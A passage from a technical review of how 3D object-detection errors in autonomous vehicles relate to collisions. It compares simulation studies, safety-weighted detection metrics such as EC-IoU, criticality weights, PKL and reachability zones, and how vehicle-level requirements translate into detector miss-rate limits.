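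| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
| All distances wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Whether an error significantly changed the odds of a collision sometimes varied with its direction or size. Rotating the cars' positions to the left had no significant effect, but rotating them 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

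The effect of a missing or extra car also depended on which car the researchers used. Compared with no error, the odds of a collision were about six times higher for the first car and five times higher for the second, but only 0.24 times as high for the third. Wrong information about the third car may have led the controller to choose a safer gap, but the researchers only suggest that the result comes from the scenario's layout.

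An effect that isn't statistically significant may still be real. There were only about 500 runs for the error in distances, and the researchers would expect about six collisions in those runs even without the error. That is too few to detect a moderate increase.

The figures probably understate the effect of an error once it occurs. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether to insert the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so only about 18% of these runs would have contained an error. The researchers recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred.

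Their distance results are harder to accept. The vehicle's smallest distance to a crossing car averaged 8.62 metres without inserted errors and 1.73 metres less in the runs just described. If 18% of those runs accounted for the whole difference, the vehicle would have had to come 9.5 metres closer in each of them, which is more than the distance available. Something other than the inserted errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look less affected, because errors with a probability of 1% or 5% left the odds of a collision close to those without errors.

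### Missed cars and needless braking

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested two simpler driving systems, an emergency brake and an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They changed only the list of detected objects, inserting errors like those someone could cause by deliberately placing objects near the road to mislead a laser scanner.

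| Error | Driving situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s | Highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Car ahead disappears for a time | Stop-and-go traffic | Fewer collisions, but less than 1 m to spare in 34.6% of runs (2.3% without errors) |
| A car that doesn't exist appears | Highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance overstated by 20% | Highway | Braking 0.5 s later on average |
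| Distance understated | Stop-and-go traffic | 46.2% more emergency braking |
| Detection switches on and off | All situations | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

The collisions after a gap in detection happened because, when the car ahead reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. The controller then restarted its assessment of the danger, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds.

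In 38.7% of the runs where a vehicle braked for a car that didn't exist, the time gap to the neighbouring vehicle dropped below 1.2 seconds, which the researchers describe as a risk of a rear-end collision. Most of the false detections that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a false positive in a few frames can make a vehicle brake.

Falsely detected cars were more dangerous at the junction that Nascimento and colleagues simulated, where they roughly doubled the odds of a collision. On a highway, a vehicle responds to a falsely detected car by braking, which increases its distance to everything ahead. At a junction, it may instead cross at a different time, when a real car may be in the way.

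Ganiuly and colleagues also tried to reduce the effects of detection failures without changing the detector. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before braking reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%, but it also delays braking for a real car that has just come into view. Slowing the vehicle whenever detection became unstable reduced highway collisions after missed detections from 27.3% to 9.4%, but increased travel time by 6.8%.

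These figures should be read with some caution, partly because the researchers don't name the simulator. They set the emergency brake to act when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and report that it acted in 6.1% of runs without errors. Yet the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds in those runs. This is possible only if the controller underestimated the time to collision.

### Do better detector scores mean better driving?

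Most developers compare detectors by their scores on recorded or simulated data, without driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, 2023) tested how accurately such scores predict how well a car drives with the detector. They trained eight kinds of laser-based detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, which gave them 16 detectors. They tested each one in the same driving system on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres, in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator.

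Researchers compared several offline scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines how much of the route the vehicle completes with its collisions and traffic violations. Two of the offline scores were planner-based. To calculate them, the researchers ran the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measured how far apart the two planned paths were. A detection error that didn't change the plan therefore didn't affect these two scores.

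The table gives the absolute value of the correlation. A value of 1 would mean that the driving result is an exact linear function of the score.

| Offline score | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP (IoU of 0.7) | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Planner-based: average distance between paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
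| Planner-based: distance between end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

All the scores were good predictors, but the ordinary ones predicted collisions better than the planner-based ones. This is surprising, because planner-based scores should ignore errors that don't matter. One possible reason is that planner-based scores compare single plans, while a crash can result from a series of errors. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation between AP and collisions to 0.955, but lowered AP's correlation with the driving score. The researchers suggest that this weighting favours cautious vehicles, which complete less of the route.

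Sixteen detectors are too few to rank reliably how well the scores predict collisions. By a standard approximation, the correlation of 0.770 between the better planner-based score and collisions has a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.92, which includes the nuScenes score's correlation of 0.907. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the 16 detectors are eight pairs. The researchers also chose half-trained detectors to get a wide range of quality, which makes correlations higher. Among detectors of similar quality, the scores would probably predict collisions much less well.

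Each data point is an average over 36 routes. Cars whose detectors miss more vehicles overall also crash more often, but a tester can't infer from this whether a particular miss would cause a crash. The results still support using offline scores for a first comparison, which takes about four minutes per detector, whereas the driving test takes three days.

Later results agree in part. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the group's earlier simulations, in which the correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP and 0.806 for the nuScenes score. The correlation rose to 0.925 when they added a safety-weighted measure of how well boxes cover the side of a vehicle that faces the camera car.

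Offline errors predict driving results less well for complete driving networks, which turn sensor data directly into a path. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares the two in several simulated towns and finds weaker correlations than earlier studies. Giving more weight to situations in which the network is uncertain improved the correlation by 13% in CARLA. These networks don't output a list of boxes for a separate planner, so the result doesn't apply directly to detectors.

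### Detected cars that the vehicle hits anyway

Most collisions in one set of tests involved objects that the software had detected. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses nuScenes recordings to examine four networks that learn detection and planning together. Because the tests use recordings, the collisions are planned paths that would hit an object, not simulated crashes. The networks had detected the object in 71% to 85% of these collisions. For the VAD network, 328 of 463 collisions involved a detected object and 96 an undetected one.

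These shares depend on what counts as a detection. One of the networks, GenAD, labels trucks, buses and trailers as cars. If a match required the right class, undetected objects would account for 32.4% of GenAD's collisions, compared with at most 18% without that requirement.

Even when the software detects a car, an error in the car's estimated distance or speed can be dangerous. Many systems estimate speed from the change in a box's position between frames. At 10 frames a second, a box that jumps 0.3 metres makes a stationary car seem to move at 3 metres per second. The same box would pass every common match rule, including a top-view IoU of 0.7.

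Suppose a vehicle drives at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) towards a stopped car. It brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as the estimated time to collision falls to 1.2 seconds. The table shows what happens if the errors stay the same until it brakes.

| Error in the matched box | Real distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 m | Stops 2.4 m before the car |
| 1.9 m too far away | 12.5 m | Stops 0.5 m before the car |
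| Car seems to move away at 3 m/s | 10.8 m | Hits it at 14 km/h |
| Both | 8.9 m | Hits it at 22 km/h |

Under the 2-metre limit on the distance between centres, the detector has found the car in all four rows, and recall is 1.

A detection failure may also cause no collision, because a tracker can bridge short runs of missed frames. In the driving system of Schreier and colleagues, the planner receives only objects that the tracker has followed for four frames in a row. This filters out a false box that lasts three frames, but it also means the planner doesn't receive a real car during its first three frames.

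The planner can also correct an earlier mistake. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that re-planning can compensate for errors in closed loop, while a test that only compares boxes lacks this feedback. If the planner makes a new plan every half second and the vehicle drives at 15 metres per second, the vehicle travels 7.5 metres between overlooking a car in one plan and accounting for it in the next. It can still stop in time unless the car was already close to its stopping distance.

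### One planner, one speed range, one simulator

The result of a closed-loop test depends on more than the detector. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) feeds the output of three detectors to two planners, PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner, and counts a run as a success if the vehicle causes no collision, stays on the road, obeys the rules and doesn't get stuck. Given the true positions of all objects, PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of runs and Diffusion Planner in 56.8%, so runs can fail without any detection error. Improving the detections raised PDM-Closed's success rate with all three detectors, but Diffusion Planner's with only two. A tester who used only one planner could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the third detector.

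In the same experiment, the other road users follow their recorded paths. A recorded car can't slow down when the vehicle ahead brakes for an object that doesn't exist, so this kind of simulation isn't suited to measuring the danger of false alarms.

Whether a missed detection leads to a collision also depends on speed. The emergency brake that Dreossi and colleagues tested uses the camera only beyond 30 metres, so a vehicle slow enough to stop within that distance depends on the camera much less than one at highway speed. Misses that are harmless at up to 40 mph could therefore cause collisions at higher speeds. Ganiuly and colleagues found this kind of difference between stop-and-go traffic and highways.

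The same test can give different results. Fremont and colleagues ran one of their unsafe cases four times on the track. The smallest distances were 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres, so two runs failed the rule and two passed. They also took the timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The largest gap between the simulated and real paths was 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and the largest gap between the five supposedly identical simulations was 1 to 4. The simulator itself is deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. If a vehicle misses a pedestrian but avoids a collision in one run, the tester would have to repeat the run several times before calling the miss benign.

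## Can the definition of failure be derived from safety?

A closed-loop test is slow, and its result holds only for the planner, speed range and simulator used. Several research groups have therefore tried to build safety into the detector's score itself. Some change how the score compares boxes or how much each vehicle counts. Others compare the path a planner would choose given the true objects with the path it would choose given the detected ones. Another approach starts from a requirement on the whole vehicle and derives which errors the detector may make.

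### Rewarding boxes on the near side

Top-view IoU gives the same score to a box one metre too near as to one a metre too far. In their 2022 paper, Liao and colleagues require that the predicted distance never exceed the true one and that the predicted box, seen from the test vehicle, cover the whole object. They argue that if both conditions hold, the planner will react at least as safely as it would to the true box.

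The far end of the box doesn't matter under this rule. A box around only the last 3 metres of a 12-metre truck fails all the usual match rules but passes this one when the test vehicle is directly behind the truck. A vehicle about to overtake, however, needs the position of the truck's far end. The researchers reply that the truck's hidden sides come into view during the manoeuvre, and the rule then applies to them.

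To grade boxes that break the rule, they use intersection over ground truth (IoGT), which is the shared area divided by the area of the true box alone. Unlike IoU, it doesn't fall when the predicted box is too large. The 2026 paper by Liao and colleagues uses this version of the score:

score = IoGT × (r₁ × r₂ × r₃)^(1/3).

IoGT here compares the boxes in the camera image. Each r is the true distance to a point on the box divided by the predicted distance, capped at 1. The three points are the nearest point of the box and its outermost visible corners on the left and right. The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the ratio, but the accompanying text makes sense only if it takes the smaller.

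Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, keep the form of IoU but give more weight to the near side of the true box. Each point in that box has the weight

(distance to the centre of the box / distance to the point)^α,

where a larger α favours the near side more strongly. With W for a weighted area, the ego-centric IoU is

EC-IoU = W(shared area) / (W(true box) + predicted area − shared area).

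Suppose a car 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall is directly ahead, with its centre 10 metres from a camera that is 1.5 metres above the road. Two predicted boxes have the right size, but one is 1 metre too near and the other is 1 metre too far away.

| Score | Box 1 m too near | Box 1 m too far away |
|---|---|---|
| Top-view IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| EC-IoU, α = 1 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
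| IoGT with distance ratios (2026) | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With a match threshold of 0.5, both boxes count as detections under IoU, but only the near one does under EC-IoU with α = 4. Whether the far box counts as a miss therefore depends on α, and the formula provides no basis for choosing its value.

The weights also vary less across a car that is farther away. At α = 1, they range from 1.25 to 0.83 across this car, but would range only from 1.04 to 0.96 if its centre were 50 metres away. EC-IoU would then hardly differ from IoU, even when a vehicle on a motorway has to start braking at that distance.

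The score based on IoGT has a different weakness. A detector that put a huge box right in front of the vehicle for every object would get a perfect score, but the vehicle would never move. The researchers acknowledge this and say their measure complements accuracy scores. In 2026 they averaged it with the nuScenes detection score. EC-IoU avoids the problem because surplus area lowers the score, and only a perfect box scores 1.

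These measures can change which detector looks better. On KITTI, the camera-based detector PGD had a higher AP for cars than SMOKE (12.82 to 12.02), but when Liao and colleagues matched boxes by EC-IoU, SMOKE was ahead (16.83 to 14.48). On nuScenes, all four detectors they tested scored much lower on EC-IoU than on IoU for trucks, while the two scores were close for cars. The researchers suspect that detectors have trouble covering the near side of large vehicles.

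The 2022 paper left open whether a safer score means fewer crashes. In the group's later simulations, the combined score predicted the collision rate better than the nuScenes score did. Most of that gain came from the combination, since the box measure alone reached a correlation of 0.814, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes score. One likely reason is that the box measure covers only matched pairs, so a missed car has no effect on it. The 2026 paper also reports that adding EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, a network that learns perception and planning together, cut its collision rate by nearly 30%.

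### Weighting each vehicle by its danger

EC-IoU can turn a match into a miss, but a missed parked car still counts as much as a missed car on a collision course. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight, called its criticality, based on three quantities. They assume that the vehicle and the object both keep their current velocity and calculate:

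- the distance between them now;
- the shortest distance they will reach;
- the time until they reach it.

Each quantity x gets a score of 1 − x²/Z², or 0 if x is larger than a limit Z that the tester chooses. The three scores combine into

criticality = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − closest-approach score) × (1 − time score).

An object therefore has full criticality if any one of its scores is 1. One of the paper's illustrations uses limits of 30 metres for the distance, 20 metres for the closest approach and 8 seconds for the time. With these limits, car A, which is 25 metres away and on a collision course, has a criticality of 1. Car B, which is driving 10 metres to one side of the vehicle at the same velocity, has a criticality of 0.89. Car C, which is 28 metres ahead and pulling away, has a criticality of 0.13.

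Recall is 0.67 whichever of the three cars the detector misses. Ceccarelli and Montecchi define a safety-weighted recall, which is the total criticality of the cars found divided by the total criticality of all the cars. It is 0.50 if the detector misses car A, 0.56 if it misses car B and 0.94 if it misses car C.

The sum for the cars found uses the detector's own estimates of position and velocity, so an error in those estimates can raise safety-weighted recall. Suppose the detector misses car B and also wrongly estimates that car C is coming straight at the vehicle. Car C's estimated criticality is then 1, and safety-weighted recall rises from 0.56 to 0.99. Reliability-weighted precision falls to 0.56 because it penalises exaggerated danger, so a tester has to look at both scores.

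The choice of the three limits can change how detectors rank. The researchers compared nine detectors on nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of limits, using an average precision based on their weighted scores. The ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 combinations when a match required the centres to be within 0.5 metres, and in 1,425 when the match limit was 4 metres. They recommend choosing the limits to fit the application, since a detector suited to a quiet motorway may not suit a city. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can check a reported score without knowing why the tester chose those limits. The highest scores came from a setting that covers very few cars, and the researchers doubt that it is practical.

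### Scoring a miss by the crash it could cause

Volk and colleagues also consider how bad a collision would be. Their metric predicts where each object and the vehicle will be over the vehicle's braking time plus 10%. If an undetected object would come closer than a set safety distance, the metric estimates the impact speed and applies a factor:

| Consequence of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
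| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Risk of minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Risk of serious injuries | 0.5 |
| High probability of death | 0 |

The safety score is a basic accuracy score multiplied by the worst factor in the frame and by a further factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the time taken to detect objects approaches the braking time. In one KITTI scene, where the researchers had raised the speeds to create a danger, a detector found five of nine objects and drew no false boxes. Precision was 100% and recall 55.5%, but the safety score was 0 because the detector missed a cyclist in the vehicle's path.

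The scale is lenient when the possible harm is less severe. If the worst consequence in that scene had been a risk of minor injuries, and the five matched boxes had an average IoU of 0.8, the basic score would be 0.68. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.51 if no detection came late, which falls in the "good" range of 0.4 to 0.6 on the researchers' scale.

Their results for simulated roads show how far such a score can depart from recall.

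| Detector | Motorway: recall | Motorway: safety score | Rural road: recall | Rural road: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

RRC found the fewest objects on both roads but got the highest safety score on each. The researchers explain that on the motorway it detected the most objects that mattered for a collision, and that the rural road had only two objects, one of which was too far away to matter.

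The published formulas can't produce RRC's rural score. The basic score is the average of two terms, one at most the recall of 0.14 and the other at most 1, so it can't exceed 0.57, and the later factors can only lower it. The researchers probably left the distant object out of the basic score as well, but the formulas don't include that step. The researchers caution that a high score doesn't guarantee that the vehicle is safe, because prediction and planning matter equally.

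### Zones that cover everything that could collide

Volk and colleagues take their safety distances from a model that assumes how other drivers will brake. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, object that another driver may act differently. Two cars in neighbouring lanes never collide if both brake in a straight line, but they can if one swerves. The same objection applies to Ceccarelli and Montecchi, who assume constant velocities.

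Topan and colleagues distinguish two properties of a zone in which the detector must perform well. A zone is complete if every dangerous object lies inside it, and sound if every object inside it is dangerous. They consider completeness essential, whereas a lack of soundness only makes the test stricter than necessary.

To build a complete zone, they use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that finds all the starting states from which a system can reach a given set of states. Here the set consists of collisions. A function ℓ is negative when the vehicle and the other car overlap, and the value function V gives the lowest ℓ they can reach within a time limit. It satisfies

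∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V = ℓ at time 0,

where H is the lowest rate of change of V that any allowed steering, braking or acceleration by the two vehicles can produce. A computer solves the equation backwards from the collision. Wherever V is negative, a collision is possible, so the other car is in the zone. The calculation is slow but needs to run only once, and the test then looks up the stored values.

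A simplified version on a straight road shows how the zone depends on motion. The vehicle can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the other car can brake at up to 6 m/s² or accelerate towards the vehicle at up to 3 m/s². The length of the zone is the largest distance they can close within an assumed time limit of 3 seconds. The next table compares this length with the criticality weight under the limits used above and with the distance the vehicle needs to stop for a stationary car, calculated earlier.

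| Missed car | Criticality | Zone | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m ahead, both at 130 km/h | 0 | Inside (40.5 m) | Inside (127 m) |
| Stationary, 45 m ahead, vehicle at 30 km/h | 1 | Inside (52 m) | Outside (10 m) |
| 15 m ahead at 90 km/h, vehicle at 54 km/h | 0.75 | Outside (10.5 m) | Inside (26 m) |
| 80 m ahead and oncoming in the same lane, both at 54 km/h | 1 | Inside (117 m) | Outside (26 m) |

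The three methods give different results for every car. The first row is the most worrying, because a criticality of 0 means that missing the car does not lower the detector's score. If that car brakes and the vehicle begins to brake equally hard one second later, the vehicle hits it. Raising the distance limit to 50 metres would give the car a weight of 0.51. Ceccarelli and Montecchi leave acceleration out of their model because errors in estimating it would add too much noise to the scores.

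The zone also depends on the assumed time limit and accelerations. With a time limit of 2 seconds, it would be 18 metres long in the first row, and the missed car would be outside it. A zone is therefore complete only under the assumptions used to calculate it.

A definition derived from safety can also be too strict. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, a later paper by the same researchers, acknowledges that the zones are typically larger than necessary and proposes splitting them by manoeuvre. Topan and colleagues leave out hidden objects and expect a separate signal, such as a map of free space, to deal with them. A search that used only their zone would therefore need a rule for occlusion.

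### Comparing the planner's choices

Another way to decide which errors matter is to compare the plan a planner makes from the true objects in a scene with the plan it makes from the detected ones, as Schreier and colleagues did. Planning KL divergence (PKL), which Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed in 2020 and the nuScenes benchmark later adopted, uses a planner that returns probabilities for the vehicle's future positions and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. For a single moment, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all positions, where p is the probability with the true objects and q the probability with the detected ones. A score of 0 means that the errors didn't change the plan.

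The divergence can be the same for an error that could cause a collision and one that could cause a needless stop. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction, and the planner gives a probability of 0.9 to stopping behind it and 0.1 to driving on. If the detector misses the car, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and the divergence is 1.15. If the road is empty instead, and the planner gives 0.9 to driving on and 0.1 to stopping, a false box that changes these to 0.2 and 0.8 also produces a divergence of 1.15.

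Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared PKL with the criticality weights. They ran a laser-based detector, SSN, on about 900 random nuScenes frames that contained cars. They repeated the comparison with up to three false cars added near the vehicle in each frame, and again with up to three detected cars removed. To get a single number from the criticality weights, they combined the weighted precision and recall into an F1 score.

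The two measures were only weakly correlated, at 0.21 on the original detections, 0.24 with false cars and 0.35 with missing cars. The correlation was highest, at 0.58, with missing cars in frames that had at most four cars. Even there, one measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

The researchers also scored SSN and a second detector, PointPillars, on a frame in which the vehicle turns right at a junction while two cars pass in front of it.

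| Detections | Weighted F1, PointPillars | Weighted F1, SSN | PKL, PointPillars | PKL, SSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As produced | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 3.67 |
| One false car added | 0.63 | 0.85 | 20.74 | 5.17 |
| Nearest car removed | 0.56 | 0.80 | 4.50 | 3.31 |

A higher F1 and a lower PKL are better, so SSN is the better detector by F1 and the worse one by PKL until the researchers add a false car. In the last row, SSN's PKL improves when it misses the car closest to the vehicle. The plan made without that car is closer to the plan made with the true objects, perhaps because two errors partly cancel out. A falsification search guided by PKL could therefore rate a scene with a dangerous miss as safer than the same scene without the miss.

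Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both measures indicate safety and that testers should use them together. Their evidence is that both scores get worse as they add more errors near the vehicle. This shows that the measures respond to nearby errors, as the criticality weights are designed to do, but the study didn't measure collisions. Two of the three researchers had proposed the criticality weights. As a next step, the team suggests asking people to judge how dangerous the scenes are.

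According to Topan and colleagues, the original PKL study found that the measure agreed with people's intuition about which errors are dangerous. But PKL depends on the planner, so if the planner would drive dangerously even with perfect detections, a detector that leaves its plan unchanged gets a perfect score. Schreier and colleagues also found that the planner-based scores they tested predicted collisions less well than the ordinary nuScenes score.

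*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* rates errors by the effort needed to avoid a collision. The simplest measure is the constant braking required. A vehicle at 15 metres per second needs to brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop for a stationary car 40 metres away. If the detector misses the car until it is 25 metres away, the vehicle needs 4.5 m/s², and at 15 metres it needs 7.5 m/s². A search for failures can use the required braking as a score, because it rises steadily before any collision happens. Whether detection at 15 metres counts as a failure depends on the road, since tyres that allow braking at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt may allow only 4 m/s² in the rain.

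### Working back from a requirement on the vehicle

Topan and colleagues point out that safety-aware metrics can rank detectors but don't establish whether any of them is good enough. For that, a tester needs a limit that comes from the whole vehicle. They cite a simple relation:

rate of dangerous errors = rate of all detection errors × share of errors that are dangerous.

If a vehicle is allowed one dangerous detection error every 10,000 hours and one error in 1,000 is dangerous, the detector can make one error every 10 hours. If one in 100 is dangerous, it can make only one every 100 hours. The share of errors that are dangerous is hard to determine. Closed-loop simulation can estimate it, but this takes a lot of computation, and the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator.

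A requirement can also set a distance within which particular errors count. Topan and colleagues give the example of a requirement that false detections must not make the vehicle brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction time of half a second. At 54 km/h, a vehicle braking at this rate needs 40 metres to stop, so a false detection of a stationary car matters if it is closer than that. At 108 km/h, the distance is 144 metres. The zone Topan and colleagues use is larger because it also includes cases in which the vehicle doesn't brake. If the vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², missing a stationary car at 54 km/h matters only within 26 metres. Under these two braking assumptions, false detections need a longer distance limit than misses, but the benchmarks use the same limit for both.

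Testers can compare the results of some measures directly with the vehicle's stopping distance. Topan and colleagues describe a measure for pedestrian detectors, proposed in 2021, that gives the greatest distance up to which every pedestrian's box reaches a chosen IoU. If the result is 20 metres and the vehicle needs 26 metres to stop from a given speed, the detector falls short at that speed. The tester still has to choose the IoU threshold.

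To set a limit on misses per frame, the tester needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each result for each true situation. Suppose it shows that the detector misses a stationary car in 50% of frames when the car is more than 30 metres away and in 10% of frames when it is closer. The vehicle drives at 54 km/h, records 10 frames a second and must detect the car from at least 26 metres away in all but one of 10,000 encounters.

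If the car comes into view at 40 metres, the detector has ten chances, seven of them beyond 30 metres. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car every time is 0.5⁷ × 0.1³, or about 1 in 128,000, which meets the requirement. If the car comes into view at 30 metres, the detector has only three chances, and the probability rises to 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times what the requirement allows.

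The result also depends on the software that uses the detector's output. If a tracker accepts a car only after three detections in a row, the detector must succeed in all three frames when the car appears at 30 metres. The probability is 0.9³, or 73%, so the vehicle finds the car too late in 27% of encounters, compared with 0.1% if one detection is enough.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that misses are independent between frames, because consecutive frames show nearly the same picture. If the detector never recognises one car in a hundred, perhaps because of its shape or colour, at least 1% of encounters fail however many frames there are. The average miss rate per frame can still look acceptable. A requirement on the vehicle therefore has to set two limits on the detector, one on misses per frame and another on how often it misses the same car throughout a run of frames.
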